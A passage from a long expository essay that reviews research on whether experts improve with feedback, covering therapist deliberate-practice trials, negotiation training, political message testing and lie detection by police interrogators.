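Random assignment can separate the effect of training from differences between therapists who choose to train and those who don't. Lagerberg and colleagues randomly assigned 37 Swedish therapists to an online course in deliberate practice or a waiting list. The course had eight weekly 75-minute sessions, spent mostly on role-play. One therapist played a patient who, for instance, doubted that the therapy was a good fit. Another replied, received comments and tried again, up to six times. Before and after the course, real patients anonymously answered six questions rating their alliance with their therapist. Lagerberg and colleagues used these ratings as a proxy for recovery, which correlates with alliance at about 0.28.

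The course did not improve the ratings. They fell by 0.40 standard deviations among the trained therapists and rose by 0.49 in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). This is weak evidence of harm, because there were only 64 usable ratings after the course, from about 6% of the therapists' sessions, and more than half the control group collected none. The course was also not a full test of deliberate practice, because the comments came mostly from fellow participants without training as coaches, and everyone worked on the same list of skills regardless of their own weaknesses.

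Trials that measure skill in exercises have had better results. Lagerberg and colleagues describe one in which therapists who took a deliberate practice workshop responded better to resistant patients than therapists who took a traditional workshop, a difference still present three months later. In another trial, practice raised scores for interpersonal skills, such as empathy, that earlier research had linked to patients' recovery. But both trials used simulated patients. In a study of seven doctoral students, training improved the students' own ratings of their alliance with patients but had no significant effect on the patients' ratings.

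*The influence of deliberate practice on skill performance in therapeutic practice* (2024), a systematic review, found only eleven studies to include. According to Lagerberg and colleagues, the review named the lack of research on patients' outcomes as a main limitation. A larger trial, *Improving responses to challenging scenarios in therapy* (2025), again tested therapists with written or acted scenarios. Researchers also disagree about what the training should consist of. In *Are We Practicing Deliberately?*, Blümel, Schmidt-Pleines and colleagues (2026) contrast choosing what to practise based on a therapist's average results with drilling predetermined small skills.

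Malins, Figueredo and colleagues (2026), in *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, gave nine NHS therapists 32 hours of training over ten weeks and measured their patients' symptoms. The training was partly guided by a machine-learning program that predicted from session recordings whether patients were likely to improve. NIHR ARC East Midlands' *Deliberate practice training approach could improve effectiveness of psychological therapy* (2026) reports that the program was about 90% accurate at identifying sessions that were going badly. The therapists' skills improved sharply. The share of patients who clearly improved rose from 65% to 75% for anxiety and from 58% to 61% for depression. Neither gain was statistically significant, and with 97 patients before the training period and 79 during it, chance could easily produce a difference of ten points.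 The study had no control group, and few patients agreed to have their sessions analysed, because they distrusted the AI system.

A German trial called DeeP should give a much better answer. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* (Berning, Sell and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan for 240 trainees and 1,000 patients. The trainees attend equally long workshops on the same material, with deliberate practice, structured feedback, both or neither. Their patients report symptoms after each session for 24 weeks and again six months later. The researchers have published the design but apparently not yet the effects on patients. Veeva's *Training of graduate students in general psychotherapeutic skills* lists another randomised trial, which compares deliberate practice with theoretical teaching in 198 participants.

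### Why feedback did not produce improvement

In 2014, two years before the American study appeared, Terence Tracey and colleagues argued in *Expertise in Psychotherapy: An Elusive Goal?* that therapists don't become more expert with experience, partly because they seldom receive good information about their results. On the podcast Psychotherapy and Applied Psychology, Tracey discusses the value of trying to disprove one's own ideas. For example, a therapist who thinks that a patient avoids arguments out of fear of rejection could decide in advance what the patient would have to say or do to disprove it.

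James Shanteau, who had sorted professions by how well their experts perform, replied with David Weiss in *Individual Expertise versus Domain Expertise* that a profession may show little expertise on average and still have expert members. Goldberg and colleagues cite the reply for a related objection, that researchers should look at particular skills as well as patients' outcomes. They answer that it has been difficult to show that therapists rated more competent get better results. Outcomes matter more for a forecast, since a skill that raters admire may not improve them.

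The therapists at the American centre could see a score for every patient before every session, which is feedback that Tracey and colleagues said therapists usually lack. They still didn't improve, and there are several possible explanations.

The centre's therapists may not have used the scores. The centre let them decide what to do with the scores, whereas the Canadian agency built them into supervision. Li, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *The "magic" of looking at that score*, analysed 5,917 sessions between 26 trainees and 456 patients. When a trainee had looked at the patient's score before a session, the patient improved more by the next one, even compared with other sessions between the same two people. Trainees may have looked when they were less rushed or better prepared, but randomised trials have also found that feedback on symptoms can improve patients' results. This only partly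 supports the explanation, because a low score can prompt a therapist to ask what is wrong and change course with that patient without the therapist learning anything that will help the next one.

Therapists also see few patients, an average of 39 over nearly five years at the American centre. Results fell slightly with each additional patient, even though some therapists had seen several hundred, which suggests that a lack of cases is not the only obstacle. But even several hundred may be too few when outcomes are so noisy. Patients' improvement varied by 1.10 standard deviations around the average, for reasons that include their circumstances, their problems and chance. A therapist who found a way to improve results by 0.1 standard deviations would be unlikely to notice it in 20 patients, because their average would have a standard error of about 0.25.

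Even when the scores are pooled across many therapists, you can't tell from them what a therapist did to produce them. A patient who feels worse on Tuesday may be reacting to a remark in last week's session or to a quarrel on Monday night, and the therapist can't go back and try a different reply. In role-play, trainees can answer the same complaint several times and compare the reactions, and they do improve at role-play. But the reactions come from a colleague or a rater, so trainees may be learning to please them instead of helping patients. A chatbot's developer could compare replies with real patients, but would still have to wait to see whether they recover or rely on a quicker proxy signal.

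The results could also be explained if therapists learned most of what they were going to learn before the records began, but any plateau in patients' outcomes would have to come very early in training. On average, therapists saw their first recorded patient about five years after starting graduate school, but half had started less than three years before, and Goldberg and colleagues found no sign that those with less previous experience improved more. They also cite a study of 23 trainees who became better at basic helping skills and at forming an alliance, while their patients' symptoms improved no more than before.

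Finally, becoming as good as the best therapists may improve patients' results only slightly. Differences between therapists explained only about 1% of the variance in patients' results at the American centre, compared with about 5% in research generally. At 1%, an average therapist who improved enough to outperform five-sixths of colleagues would raise patients' results by only about 0.11 standard deviations. This limits what therapists can gain by imitating one another, but not what a new method could achieve, because even the best therapists in the sample may be far from the best possible.

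## Experiments with negotiators and professional persuaders

Negotiation exercises avoid most of the noise that makes it hard for therapists to learn from patients' scores, because researchers can calculate exactly how much a pair of negotiators gained and how much more they could have gained.

### Trades that negotiators miss

Suppose a restaurant is buying an oven and has to agree with the seller on delivery and payment dates. Each side knows only what the options are worth to itself.

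| Issue | Option | Value to the buyer | Value to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | In 1 week | £4,000 | £0 |
| | In 3 weeks | £2,000 | £1,000 |
| | In 5 weeks | £0 | £2,000 |
| Payment | After 60 days | £2,000 | £0 |
| | After 30 days | £1,000 | £2,000 |
| | On delivery | £0 | £4,000 |

If the buyer and seller compromise on both issues, with delivery in three weeks and payment after 30 days, each gains £3,000. If the seller instead delivers in a week and the buyer pays on delivery, each gains £4,000. Researchers call such a trade logrolling. It works because each side concedes the issue that matters less to it.

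Negotiators who compromise on both issues may never discover that they each lost £1,000. The buyer got half of what was at stake on each issue and saw the seller make concessions too, so the deal looks fair. To spot the loss, the buyer would have to know the seller's payoffs, which sellers usually have reason to hide. Many negotiators also assume that whatever is good for one side must be equally bad for the other, an error psychologists call the fixed-pie assumption. Someone who believes this has no reason to ask which issue the other side cares about more.

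People can learn to make these trades through repetition. In *Integrative Bargaining in a Competitive Market* (1985), Max Bazerman, Thomas Magliozzi and Margaret Neale had participants play buyers and sellers in a market, where they could make a series of multi-issue deals with different partners. As participants gained experience, their deals came closer to the ones that gave both sides the most. A market may be an unusually good place to learn this because, unlike someone who negotiates a salary every few years, a buyer who makes £3,000 with one seller and £4,000 with the next can see that the earlier deal was poor.

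The psychologist Leigh Thompson found in experiments from 1990 that practice made negotiators better at trading one issue for another, but not at spotting issues on which both sides wanted the same thing. Suppose the restaurant and the seller would both prefer to have the oven installed on a Monday. If each assumes that the other wants Friday, they may settle on Wednesday, and both will think they have won a concession. Trades may be easier to learn because the other side resists harder on some issues than on others, which is a clue to its priorities. Negotiators get fewer clues to a shared preference, especially if both sides hide it in the hope of getting something in return.

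### Training negotiators

If the missing feedback is the other side's payoffs, an obvious remedy is to reveal them after each exercise. Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven (2003), in *Learning Negotiations Skills*, compared this method and three others with learning from experience alone. The other three were teaching the principles of negotiation, having people compare examples of the same principle, and letting them watch skilled negotiators. People who compared examples or watched skilled negotiators reached deals that were better for both sides than those reached by people who learned from experience alone.

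Neither revealing the payoffs nor teaching the principles produced results significantly different from those of any other group, so we can't tell from this experiment whether these two methods were useless or nearly as good as the successful ones. In an earlier experiment, Thompson and Terri DeHarpport (1994) found that negotiators reached better joint deals after seeing the other side's payoffs from a previous exercise. Accurate feedback probably helps, but people still have to work out from it what to do differently when the issues and payoffs change.

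The people who watched skilled negotiators improved the most but were the least able to explain what they had learned. Nadler and colleagues concluded that these participants had picked up knowledge they could not put into words. Participants' written accounts of the task strongly predicted how well they negotiated only in the group that compared examples. Testing what people can say about negotiating may therefore miss much of their skill.

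Thompson, Dedre Gentner and Jeffrey Loewenstein studied why comparison helps. In an experiment from 2000, 88 management students read two short business cases that illustrated the same bargaining principle. Some wrote advice for the person in each case, while the others compared the cases to find what they had in common. Those who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the principle in a face-to-face negotiation afterwards. None of the students who wrote advice noticed the parallel, even though both cases were on the same page. People who study one case tend to remember it as a story about, say, a shipping company, and don't think of it when they are bargaining over a salary. Comparing two cases makes them look for the principle the cases share.

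Longer training also seems to change how people think about negotiation. Van Boven and Thompson (2003), in *A Look into the Mind of the Negotiator*, studied negotiators' mental models, their ideas of what a negotiation involves and how its parts relate. Training through practice was more likely than instruction to give people mental models like those of negotiators who had reached the best possible deals. After ten weeks of such training, people's models resembled those of successful beginners but were more abstract. Changes in mental models are weaker evidence of skill than better deals, because someone can understand a negotiation well and still bargain badly.

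We know much less about whether any of this carries over to real deals. The Program on Negotiation's *Putting Negotiation Training to Work* says executive education has yet to solve this problem, since managers return to a busy office and forget what they learned. Transfer is also hard to measure, because outside an exercise nobody knows both sides' payoffs. A company that sends its buyers on a course can see whether prices fall, but not whether its buyers are still missing trades that would benefit both sides. AI negotiators that practise in simulations will get exact scores, as students do in classroom exercises, but their developers will face the same doubt about whether the skills transfer.

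### Professionals' predictions of what will persuade

Political consultants have an even harder time learning from experience than negotiators, because a negotiator knows the price that was agreed, while a consultant sees an election result that depends on many things besides the message. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people in this position learn to recognise persuasive messages anyway.

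The researchers collected 172 short messages on 21 political issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt, from sources including advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. In a survey experiment, they randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or to read none, then asked for their opinions. They compared the groups to estimate each message's effect. They then asked 1,524 people who worked in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects.

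Political practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade. The public overestimated the messages' effects, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. According to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, 65% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than ten years, and Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that 91% had been directly involved in developing messages. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue made their predictions meaningfully more accurate. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, adds from an interview with Broockman that the practitioners didn't agree with one another either, so they were not all following the same mistaken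 rule.

The test may understate what practitioners know. Somebody had already judged each of the 172 messages good enough to publish, so the worst ideas were missing. A professional might easily beat an amateur at writing a sensible message from scratch and still be unable to rank eight sensible messages on the same issue. The estimates of the messages' effects also contain sampling error. There were only about 390 survey responses per message, including the control group's, which makes effects of a few points hard to measure. This error would make everybody's predictions look less accurate than they were and shrink any gap between practitioners and the public.

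Professionals did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, practitioners of behavioural science and members of the public forecast how seven messages would affect Americans' mask-wearing and attitudes to masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the public, and forecasts correlated with the actual effects, though all three groups overestimated them. Seven messages are a small sample, and some of the experts' advantage could come from knowing that such messages usually do little, rather than from knowing which would work best.

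### Asking people whether a message is persuasive

Campaigns that distrust their own judgement often ask members of the audience how convincing draft messages are. These ratings are fast and cheap to collect, and they resemble the thumbs-up clicks that chatbot developers gather. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe looked at 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both the ratings and the actual effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in only 58% of the pairs. O'Keefe found that this was not significantly better than guessing, but it is close to the usual threshold for significance, so ratings may carry a little information.

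Defenders of ratings often cite *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, in which James Dillard and colleagues combined 40 estimates and found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people thought a message was and their attitudes after seeing it. They concluded that ratings were useful for designing campaigns. O'Keefe objects that this correlation is across people, whereas campaign designers need to compare messages. In the following invented example, three people watch ad A and three others watch ad B.

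| | Viewers' ratings out of 10 | Average rating | Changes in the same viewers' opinions (pp) | Average change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 9, 7, 5 | 7 | 8, 5, 2 | 5 |
| Ad B | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 9, 6, 3 | 6 |

Across the six viewers, ratings and changes of opinion have a correlation of 0.88. People who liked their ad changed their opinions more, perhaps because they were already sympathetic to the candidate. But a campaign that picked the ad with the higher average rating would pick A, even though B works better. The correlation between viewers can't be used to decide which ad to run. O'Keefe had made the same mistake in earlier work, and later used it as an example of faulty reasoning.

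Collecting more ratings would not solve this problem, since a campaign with a million viewers would still choose the wrong ad.

For *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, researchers asked people early in the COVID-19 pandemic to rate many short messages about preventing infection. Several scored significantly higher than a control message. The researchers then used the ratings to choose four messages and randomly assigned people to see different ones. All four increased people's intention to follow health guidelines compared with seeing no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health message across three studies.

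A better cheap measure is to ask people about the topic instead of the message, and compare their answers with those of people who saw something else. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe examined 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A campaign can therefore usually choose between two versions by their effect on opinions, without waiting to see what people do. This may not hold for every kind of persuasion, since the experiments with AI described earlier found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on actions.

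### What campaigns gain by testing

Many American campaigns now test their advertisements in this way before they pay to broadcast them. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers every relevant experiment that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable for the 2018 and 2020 elections. These 146 experiments tested 617 video ads on about 500,000 participants. Because the set is complete, campaigns could not have withheld their failures or their best discoveries.

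Each participant watched one of a campaign's ads or, in the control group, an unrelated public service video, such as one about texting while driving. They then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of the ads' true effects, which Hewitt and colleagues estimated by removing the variation that chance alone would produce. The 1.4 pp figure includes a correction from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

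| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Spread of true effects between ads |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 pp | 1.4 pp |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp |

The differences between ads are small in absolute terms, but the standard deviation of their effects is, on average, 51% of the average effect. A campaign that finds an ad one standard deviation better than average therefore gets about 50% more persuasion for the same money.

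Theories of persuasion were little help in finding those ads. Research assistants coded the ads for features that academics or campaign professionals consider important, including negative tone, anger, new facts, the type of speaker and how expensive the ad looked. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether each feature predicted larger effects. Only one of 39 comparisons across elections gave a consistent and statistically significant result: pushier ads did more to improve opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races. Even pushiness did not reliably predict effects on vote choice. Together, the main features explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. Features that worked in 2018 often failed in 2020, so a campaign could not have known in advance which ones to use.

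Testing is valuable because it lets a campaign choose the best of several ads. If the ads' effects follow a bell curve with a spread of 51% of the average, and the campaign could measure them without error, the best ad would on average compare with an untested one as follows:

| Ads tested | Expected effect of the best, relative to an average ad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 1.78 |
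| 20 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 2.28 |

Testing five ads instead of one adds 59% to the effect of the best ad, but going from 20 to 100 adds only another 17%. Real tests contain errors, so actual gains would be smaller.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated the gains for a typical US Senate campaign, allowing for such errors. They assumed that making an ad costs $15,000, that testing costs $2.50 per participant, and that without testing a campaign spends $200 on advertising for each vote it gains. Under these assumptions, a campaign should spend about 10–13% of its media budget on experiments. A campaign with $1 million would gain 1,581 votes on top of the 5,000 it would gain without testing, an increase of 32%. One with $5 million would gain 15,197 on top of 25,000, an increase of 61%. The richer campaign benefits more because it can afford to test more ads on more people and then show the winning ad to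 a larger audience.

These votes are simulated, and nobody has confirmed the results in an election. To match the estimate of $200 per vote, the researchers had to reduce the effects measured in surveys by a factor of about 100. They assumed that the differences between ads shrink by the same proportion, which no one had tested. The best ad in a survey might be one whose effect fades quickly. Somewhat reassuringly, policy ads that did better in one test also tended to do better when researchers retested them six months later. But a strategist writing in the newsletter Weekend Reading objects that such tests cannot show whether a message would get people's attention amid the political noise outside a survey, where nobody has to watch it.

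Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that in contests between a Republican and a Democrat, contact from campaigns almost never persuaded a meaningful number of voters. They argue that campaigns can still use experiments to find the voters who are open to persuasion.

### Individual experience and organised tests

Randomised tests remove several obstacles that keep an individual from learning. A consultant with ten years' experience has been through five national elections, each with a different candidate and opponent, and never finds out how ads the campaign rejected would have done. A test shows the campaign how every version did, including those it will not use.

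A test also provides enough cases to detect a difference as small as 1 pp, which no consultant could see by watching audiences. Suppose one ad is better than another by that much, and people's answers vary by 25 points around what their age, party and other characteristics would predict. If 5,000 people watch each ad, the better one will come out ahead 98% of the time. With 500 viewers each, which is closer to the average in Swayable's experiments, it will come out ahead 74% of the time. A campaign that chooses correctly about three times out of four will still do much better over many choices than one that guesses.

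Testing may teach an organisation more than which ad to run. Hewitt and colleagues cite research by Rembrand Koning, Sharique Hasan and Aaron Chatterji, which found that businesses perform better when they experiment on their products, partly because the whole organisation learns from the results. But persuasion offers fewer lasting lessons than a firm might hope. If negative ads work in one election but not the next, a campaign cannot rely on its earlier results to decide what to write and has to test again.

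Professionals can find the more persuasive message by running an experiment, but they don't seem to have learned much from testing about how to recognise it without one. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, a blog post from a company that promotes message testing, notes that 53% of the practitioners in the study by Broockman and colleagues said they often used rigorous tests. Yet the information available to practitioners in their work did not meaningfully explain how accurate their predictions were. A chatbot's developer can train the model directly on test results, though the model will need new tests if what persuades people keeps changing.

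## Tests of interrogators and other professional lie detectors

A campaign can test an ad by asking viewers for their opinion a minute later. Police officers and judges can't check their judgments of a person's honesty as quickly, because the only person in the room who knows the truth may have good reason to hide it. Psychologists therefore test lie detection by recording people they have asked to lie or tell the truth, then having students or professionals judge the recordings.

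### Students and professionals

Bond and DePaulo combined 206 reports of lie-detection experiments, with 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, slightly better than guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but about 47% of the lies. The best group averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but results far from the average came mostly from small samples, which are most affected by chance.

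The judges included 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, such as detectives, customs officials, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In 19 studies, professionals and other people judged the same statements. The professionals did worse by 0.025 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from 0.105 worse to 0.055 better), so any advantage was tiny. Adults do no better when judging children, according to Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, which summarises a 2017 meta-analysis in which professionals and laypeople were both close to chance.

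The lies staged in experiments differ from the ones that professionals care about. In the typical study, the judge saw 16 strangers speak for less than a minute each, and more than half the groups of speakers had no particular incentive to be convincing. Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies facial expressions, has argued that liars give themselves away when the stakes are high and their emotions are strong. In experiments that varied the speakers' incentives, lies were slightly easier to detect, by 0.17 standard deviations, when speakers had more to gain. But Bond and DePaulo found no such effect when they compared different studies. Speakers with an incentive also looked less honest whether or not they were lying, so a nervous suspect who is innocent may look dishonest too.

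Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull got a more favourable result in 2004 with recordings of real police interviews. They showed 99 British police officers clips of suspects whose statements the researchers could check against other evidence, and the officers judged about 65% of the clips correctly. Officers who said they paid attention to the suspect's story did better, and those who mentioned signs such as looking away did worse. Because no civilians judged the same clips, we can't tell whether the officers were unusually skilled or the lies unusually easy to spot.

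### A bias towards guilt

Police training often includes lessons in spotting liars. *I'm Innocent!* (Kassin and Fong, 1999) tested training in the Reid technique, a widely taught American method of interrogation that includes signs of lying to look for. Sixteen participants either committed a mock crime, such as shoplifting, or did something similar but innocent, and all denied the crime under interrogation. Forty observers, some of whom had been trained in the technique, then watched the recordings. The trained observers were less accurate than the others, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their verdicts.

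Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, showed recordings of eight suspects, four of them guilty, to 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario. The investigators were more confident but no more accurate than 40 students, half of whom had been through the training. Participants with training or more experience were more likely to judge that a suspect was lying.

When suspects deny a crime, someone who distrusts everybody will give the same verdicts as someone who thinks everybody is guilty. Confessions separate the two, because disbelieving a confession means judging the suspect innocent. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, recorded prison inmates confessing to their own crimes and, in separate interviews, to crimes they had not committed. The inmates based their false confessions on one- or two-sentence descriptions of other inmates'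 crimes. Students and investigators then judged ten confessions, half of them false. The table converts their results into verdicts on 100 confessions, rounded to whole numbers.

| | True confessions believed (out of 50) | False confessions believed (out of 50) | All confessions believed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 students | 31 | 23 | 54 | 58 |
| 57 investigators | 32 | 34 | 66 | 48 |

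The number of confessions believed measures bias. Investigators believed 66 out of 100, compared with the students' 54, so the investigators leaned towards judging people guilty rather than towards distrusting what they said. The gap between the first two columns measures the ability to tell true confessions from false ones. Students believed eight more true confessions than false ones, while investigators believed two more false ones than true ones. The investigators' accuracy of 48% was not significantly different from guessing, but it was significantly worse than the students'. The investigators were nevertheless more confident, rating their confidence at 7.4 out of 10 on average, compared with the students' 6.2.

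In a second experiment, Kassin and colleagues told participants in advance that half the confessions were false. The investigators' bias towards believing confessions disappeared, but the investigators became neither more accurate nor less confident. Telling people how common lies are can therefore correct their bias without making them better at detecting lies. A bias towards belief may be sensible at a police station if most of the confessions there are true.

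The investigators in the first experiment had worked in law enforcement for an average of 11 years. Those with more experience were less accurate (a correlation of −0.26) and believed more of the false confessions (0.37). These correlations come from 57 volunteers and ten recordings, so they are only weak evidence that experience makes police officers worse at judging confessions, but they don't suggest that it makes them better.

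Both students and investigators did better when they only heard the confessions, with 59% correct compared with 48% for those who also saw the speaker. Bond and DePaulo found a similar pattern across their studies: judges who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, and those who heard the speaker were right 53–54% of the time. Seeing a speaker's face seems to help judges little and to distract them somewhat.

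### Why the job teaches so little

The most obvious reason why investigators don't improve is that, like everyone else, they learn of most lies late and from outside evidence, or never. Bond and DePaulo report that when Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked 202 students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie, the students rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. By the time the truth comes out, people may not remember how the liar looked or sounded, so they can't connect the lie with any sign they noticed. The students could describe only lies that had been discovered.

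Confessions give investigators one kind of quick feedback, but it can mislead them. Suppose a detective decides that 100 suspects are lying, and 60 of them are guilty. Under interrogation, 30 of the guilty suspects and 4 of the innocent ones confess. The detective counts all 34 confessions as correct judgements. The 36 innocent suspects who don't confess look the same to the detective as the 30 guilty ones who held out. The detective misjudged 40 of the 100 suspects, but the interrogations don't reveal any of these errors.

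Courts don't reliably correct such errors. Kassin and colleagues report that a full or partial confession was part of the evidence in 20–25% of the cases in which DNA later cleared a convicted person. Police, prosecutors and juries can therefore all believe a false confession, though this figure doesn't measure how many confessions are false. In 1989, five boys aged 14 to 16 confessed to an attack on a jogger in New York's Central Park, and juries convicted them. Thirteen years later, an imprisoned murderer confessed to attacking the jogger alone, and DNA tests supported this. A detective who took the boys' confessions as proof of good judgement would not have been corrected until then.

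An early belief in guilt can also affect how investigators interpret later evidence. FIU News (2018) describes a study by the psychologist Steve Charman in which 89 American officers, with an average of 20 years' experience, showed this bias. When this happens, the later evidence is no longer an independent test of the early belief.

If every suspect who confessed were labelled guilty, a program trained on police interviews would learn to identify people who confess under pressure as well as people who are guilty.

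Detectives may still be experts at other parts of their work. *The Making of an Expert Detective* reports that accredited murder detectives in England thought of far more adequate hypotheses and lines of inquiry than novice officers did. In Norway, which develops its detectives differently, highly experienced detectives did marginally worse than novices with a bachelor's degree. Experience alone was not enough here either, but the English result suggests that investigators can learn to look for evidence even if they don't learn to detect lies from people's faces.

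### Weak signs or wrong signs

Judges may be inaccurate because they look for the wrong signs, in which case better instruction would help, or because liars give few signs. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) investigated which explanation matters more. They used the lens model, which splits a judge's accuracy into the validity of the cues and the judge's use of them.

People judging whether someone is lying mainly go wrong by treating weak signs as strong ones. Across studies, the average sign had a correlation of about 0.25 with their verdicts and only 0.09 with lying. Still, over 57 signs, those more strongly related to lying were generally also more strongly related to verdicts. For example, liars tend to give fewer details (a correlation of −0.20 between details and lying), and judges tend to distrust speakers who give few (−0.37 between details and being judged a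 liar). Judges also tend to distrust speakers who seem incompetent (0.59), which is a mistake, since liars seem no less competent than honest people. When researchers asked about signs of lying in 58 countries, the most common answer in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact, which is practically unrelated to lying. People's verdicts depend less on eye contact than these answers suggest, with a correlation of 0.28 between looking away and being judged a liar.

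To combine several signs at once, Hartwig and Bond drew on 59 samples in which researchers had predicted lying from at least two signs, and 30 in which they had predicted judges' verdicts. The results were

0.21 (accuracy) = 0.36 (predictability) × 0.63 (consistency) × 0.93 (matching)

Predictability is far below the average of about 0.8 for other judgement tasks, while matching is higher than usual. The calculations below use this equation to show how much each kind of improvement would help.

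| Change | Accuracy (correlation) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Judges give every sign the right weight | 0.23 |
| Judges apply their own rule with perfect consistency | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.36 |
| Signs become twice as valid, with no change in the judges | 0.42 |

Doubling the validity of the signs would help more than making the judges perfect. The correlation of 0.21 comes from judges' average scores, not single verdicts, so the earlier formula for converting correlations into percentages doesn't apply. The correlation is therefore consistent with the 54% accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found.

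Hartwig and Bond could not measure matching directly, so they calculated it from the other three figures, assuming that judges pick up nothing useful beyond the signs on the researchers' lists. If judges pick up as much beyond those lists as they do in other tasks, matching could be as low as 0.73. Even then, giving every sign the right weight would raise accuracy only to about 0.27. They conclude that the best way to improve lie detection is to make liars and honest people behave more differently, for instance through the questions interviewers ask.

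### The dispute over exceptional lie detectors

Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman claimed in 2004 that, after testing more than 12,000 people, they had found 29 who could reliably spot liars by watching them. They called these people wizards. Nobody should have this ability if liars give off only weak signs. Candidates first judged videos of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions. Those who scored at least 90% went on to tests with other kinds of lies, where the passing score was 80%.

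Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied in 2007 that luck could explain the results. If 12,000 people each judged ten statements, with the ordinary 54% chance of being right about each, about 240 would get at least nine right. If those 240 took two more tests of ten statements, about 40 would score at least 80% on one or both by luck, but only about two would do so on both. The strength of the evidence that the 29 wizards have special ability therefore depends on how many people took the tests and how many passed each one.

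O'Sullivan replied that Bond and Uysal had misrepresented how the experts were selected and had ignored one class of them. O'Sullivan also pointed out that experts from different professions made different kinds of errors and that this pattern had recurred, which would be surprising if the experts had just been lucky.

The clearest way to tell skill from luck is to have the wizards judge many new statements. Those who were lucky would fall back towards 54%, while real experts would stay near their old scores. Hartwig and Bond cite a later meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which found that individuals hardly differ in their ability to detect lies. This makes a large group of wizards unlikely but does not rule out a few. Even a few would matter for a forecast, because they would show that voices and faces contain more information than researchers have measured, and a machine might learn to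 use it.

### What training adds

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies with 3,614 participants, mostly students, and compared trained judges with untrained ones. Training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. The judges assessed about 20 statements each, so luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If luck accounts for nearly all the variation between judges, training raised accuracy by about 4 points, from 54% to 58%.

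| Training | Studies | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling judges whether each verdict was right | 4 | 0.19 |
| Signs in body language and voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| Signs in what people say | 7 | 0.65 |
| A combination | 9 | 0.34 |

Training that focuses on what people say teaches judges to look for features such as rich detail and logical structure. By the same calculation, it would add about 7 points. Its advantage fits Hartwig and Bond's finding that details are among the more useful signs.

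Telling judges whether they were right had little effect, and once Hauch and colleagues removed one unusually successful study, the gain fell to 0.06, indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that judges learned only that they had made a mistake, not which sign had misled them. Half the programmes that reported their length lasted 30 minutes or less, so judges also saw far too few statements to learn weak signs. These studies therefore provide little evidence about what a learner could get from accurate feedback on a million statements.

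Training can also change judges' bias. In the 11 studies that reported truths and lies separately, trained judges caught more lies (a gain of 0.42) but were hardly better at recognising truths (0.06). Programmes that taught signs of honesty helped more with truths, improving their recognition by 0.78. Hauch and colleagues describe experiments by Jaume Masip and colleagues in which even useless signs made people more likely to answer "lie" when the signs were presented as signs of lying, and "truth" when they were presented as signs of honesty.

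The true gain may be smaller than 0.33. The gain was 0.37 in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones, which suggests that smaller gains are less likely to be published. Results have also varied for particular courses. Kassin and Fong's observers lost 0.67 standard deviations after training in the Reid technique, while participants in a 2009 study by J. Pete Blair that included the same technique gained 1.26. Blair used interviews from actual theft cases, where the signs taught in training may have been more useful than in interviews about a mock crime.

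### Holding back the evidence

Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues have developed an interviewing method, called the strategic use of evidence, that creates stronger signs of lying. It relies on guilty and innocent people wanting to reveal different things. An innocent suspect usually has no reason to hide having been near the scene of a crime, whereas a guilty one would prefer not to mention it.

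Suppose a laptop has vanished from an office, and the door's electronic log shows that a certain employee's card opened it at 6:10 that evening. An interviewer who starts by mentioning the log gives a guilty employee the chance to invent a reason for going in, such as returning a folder. The strategic interviewer takes a different course:

1. Before the interview, the interviewer considers how an innocent person's card could have opened the door. The employee might have gone in to return something, or lent the card to a colleague.
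2. The interviewer asks the employee to describe the whole evening, without mentioning the log.
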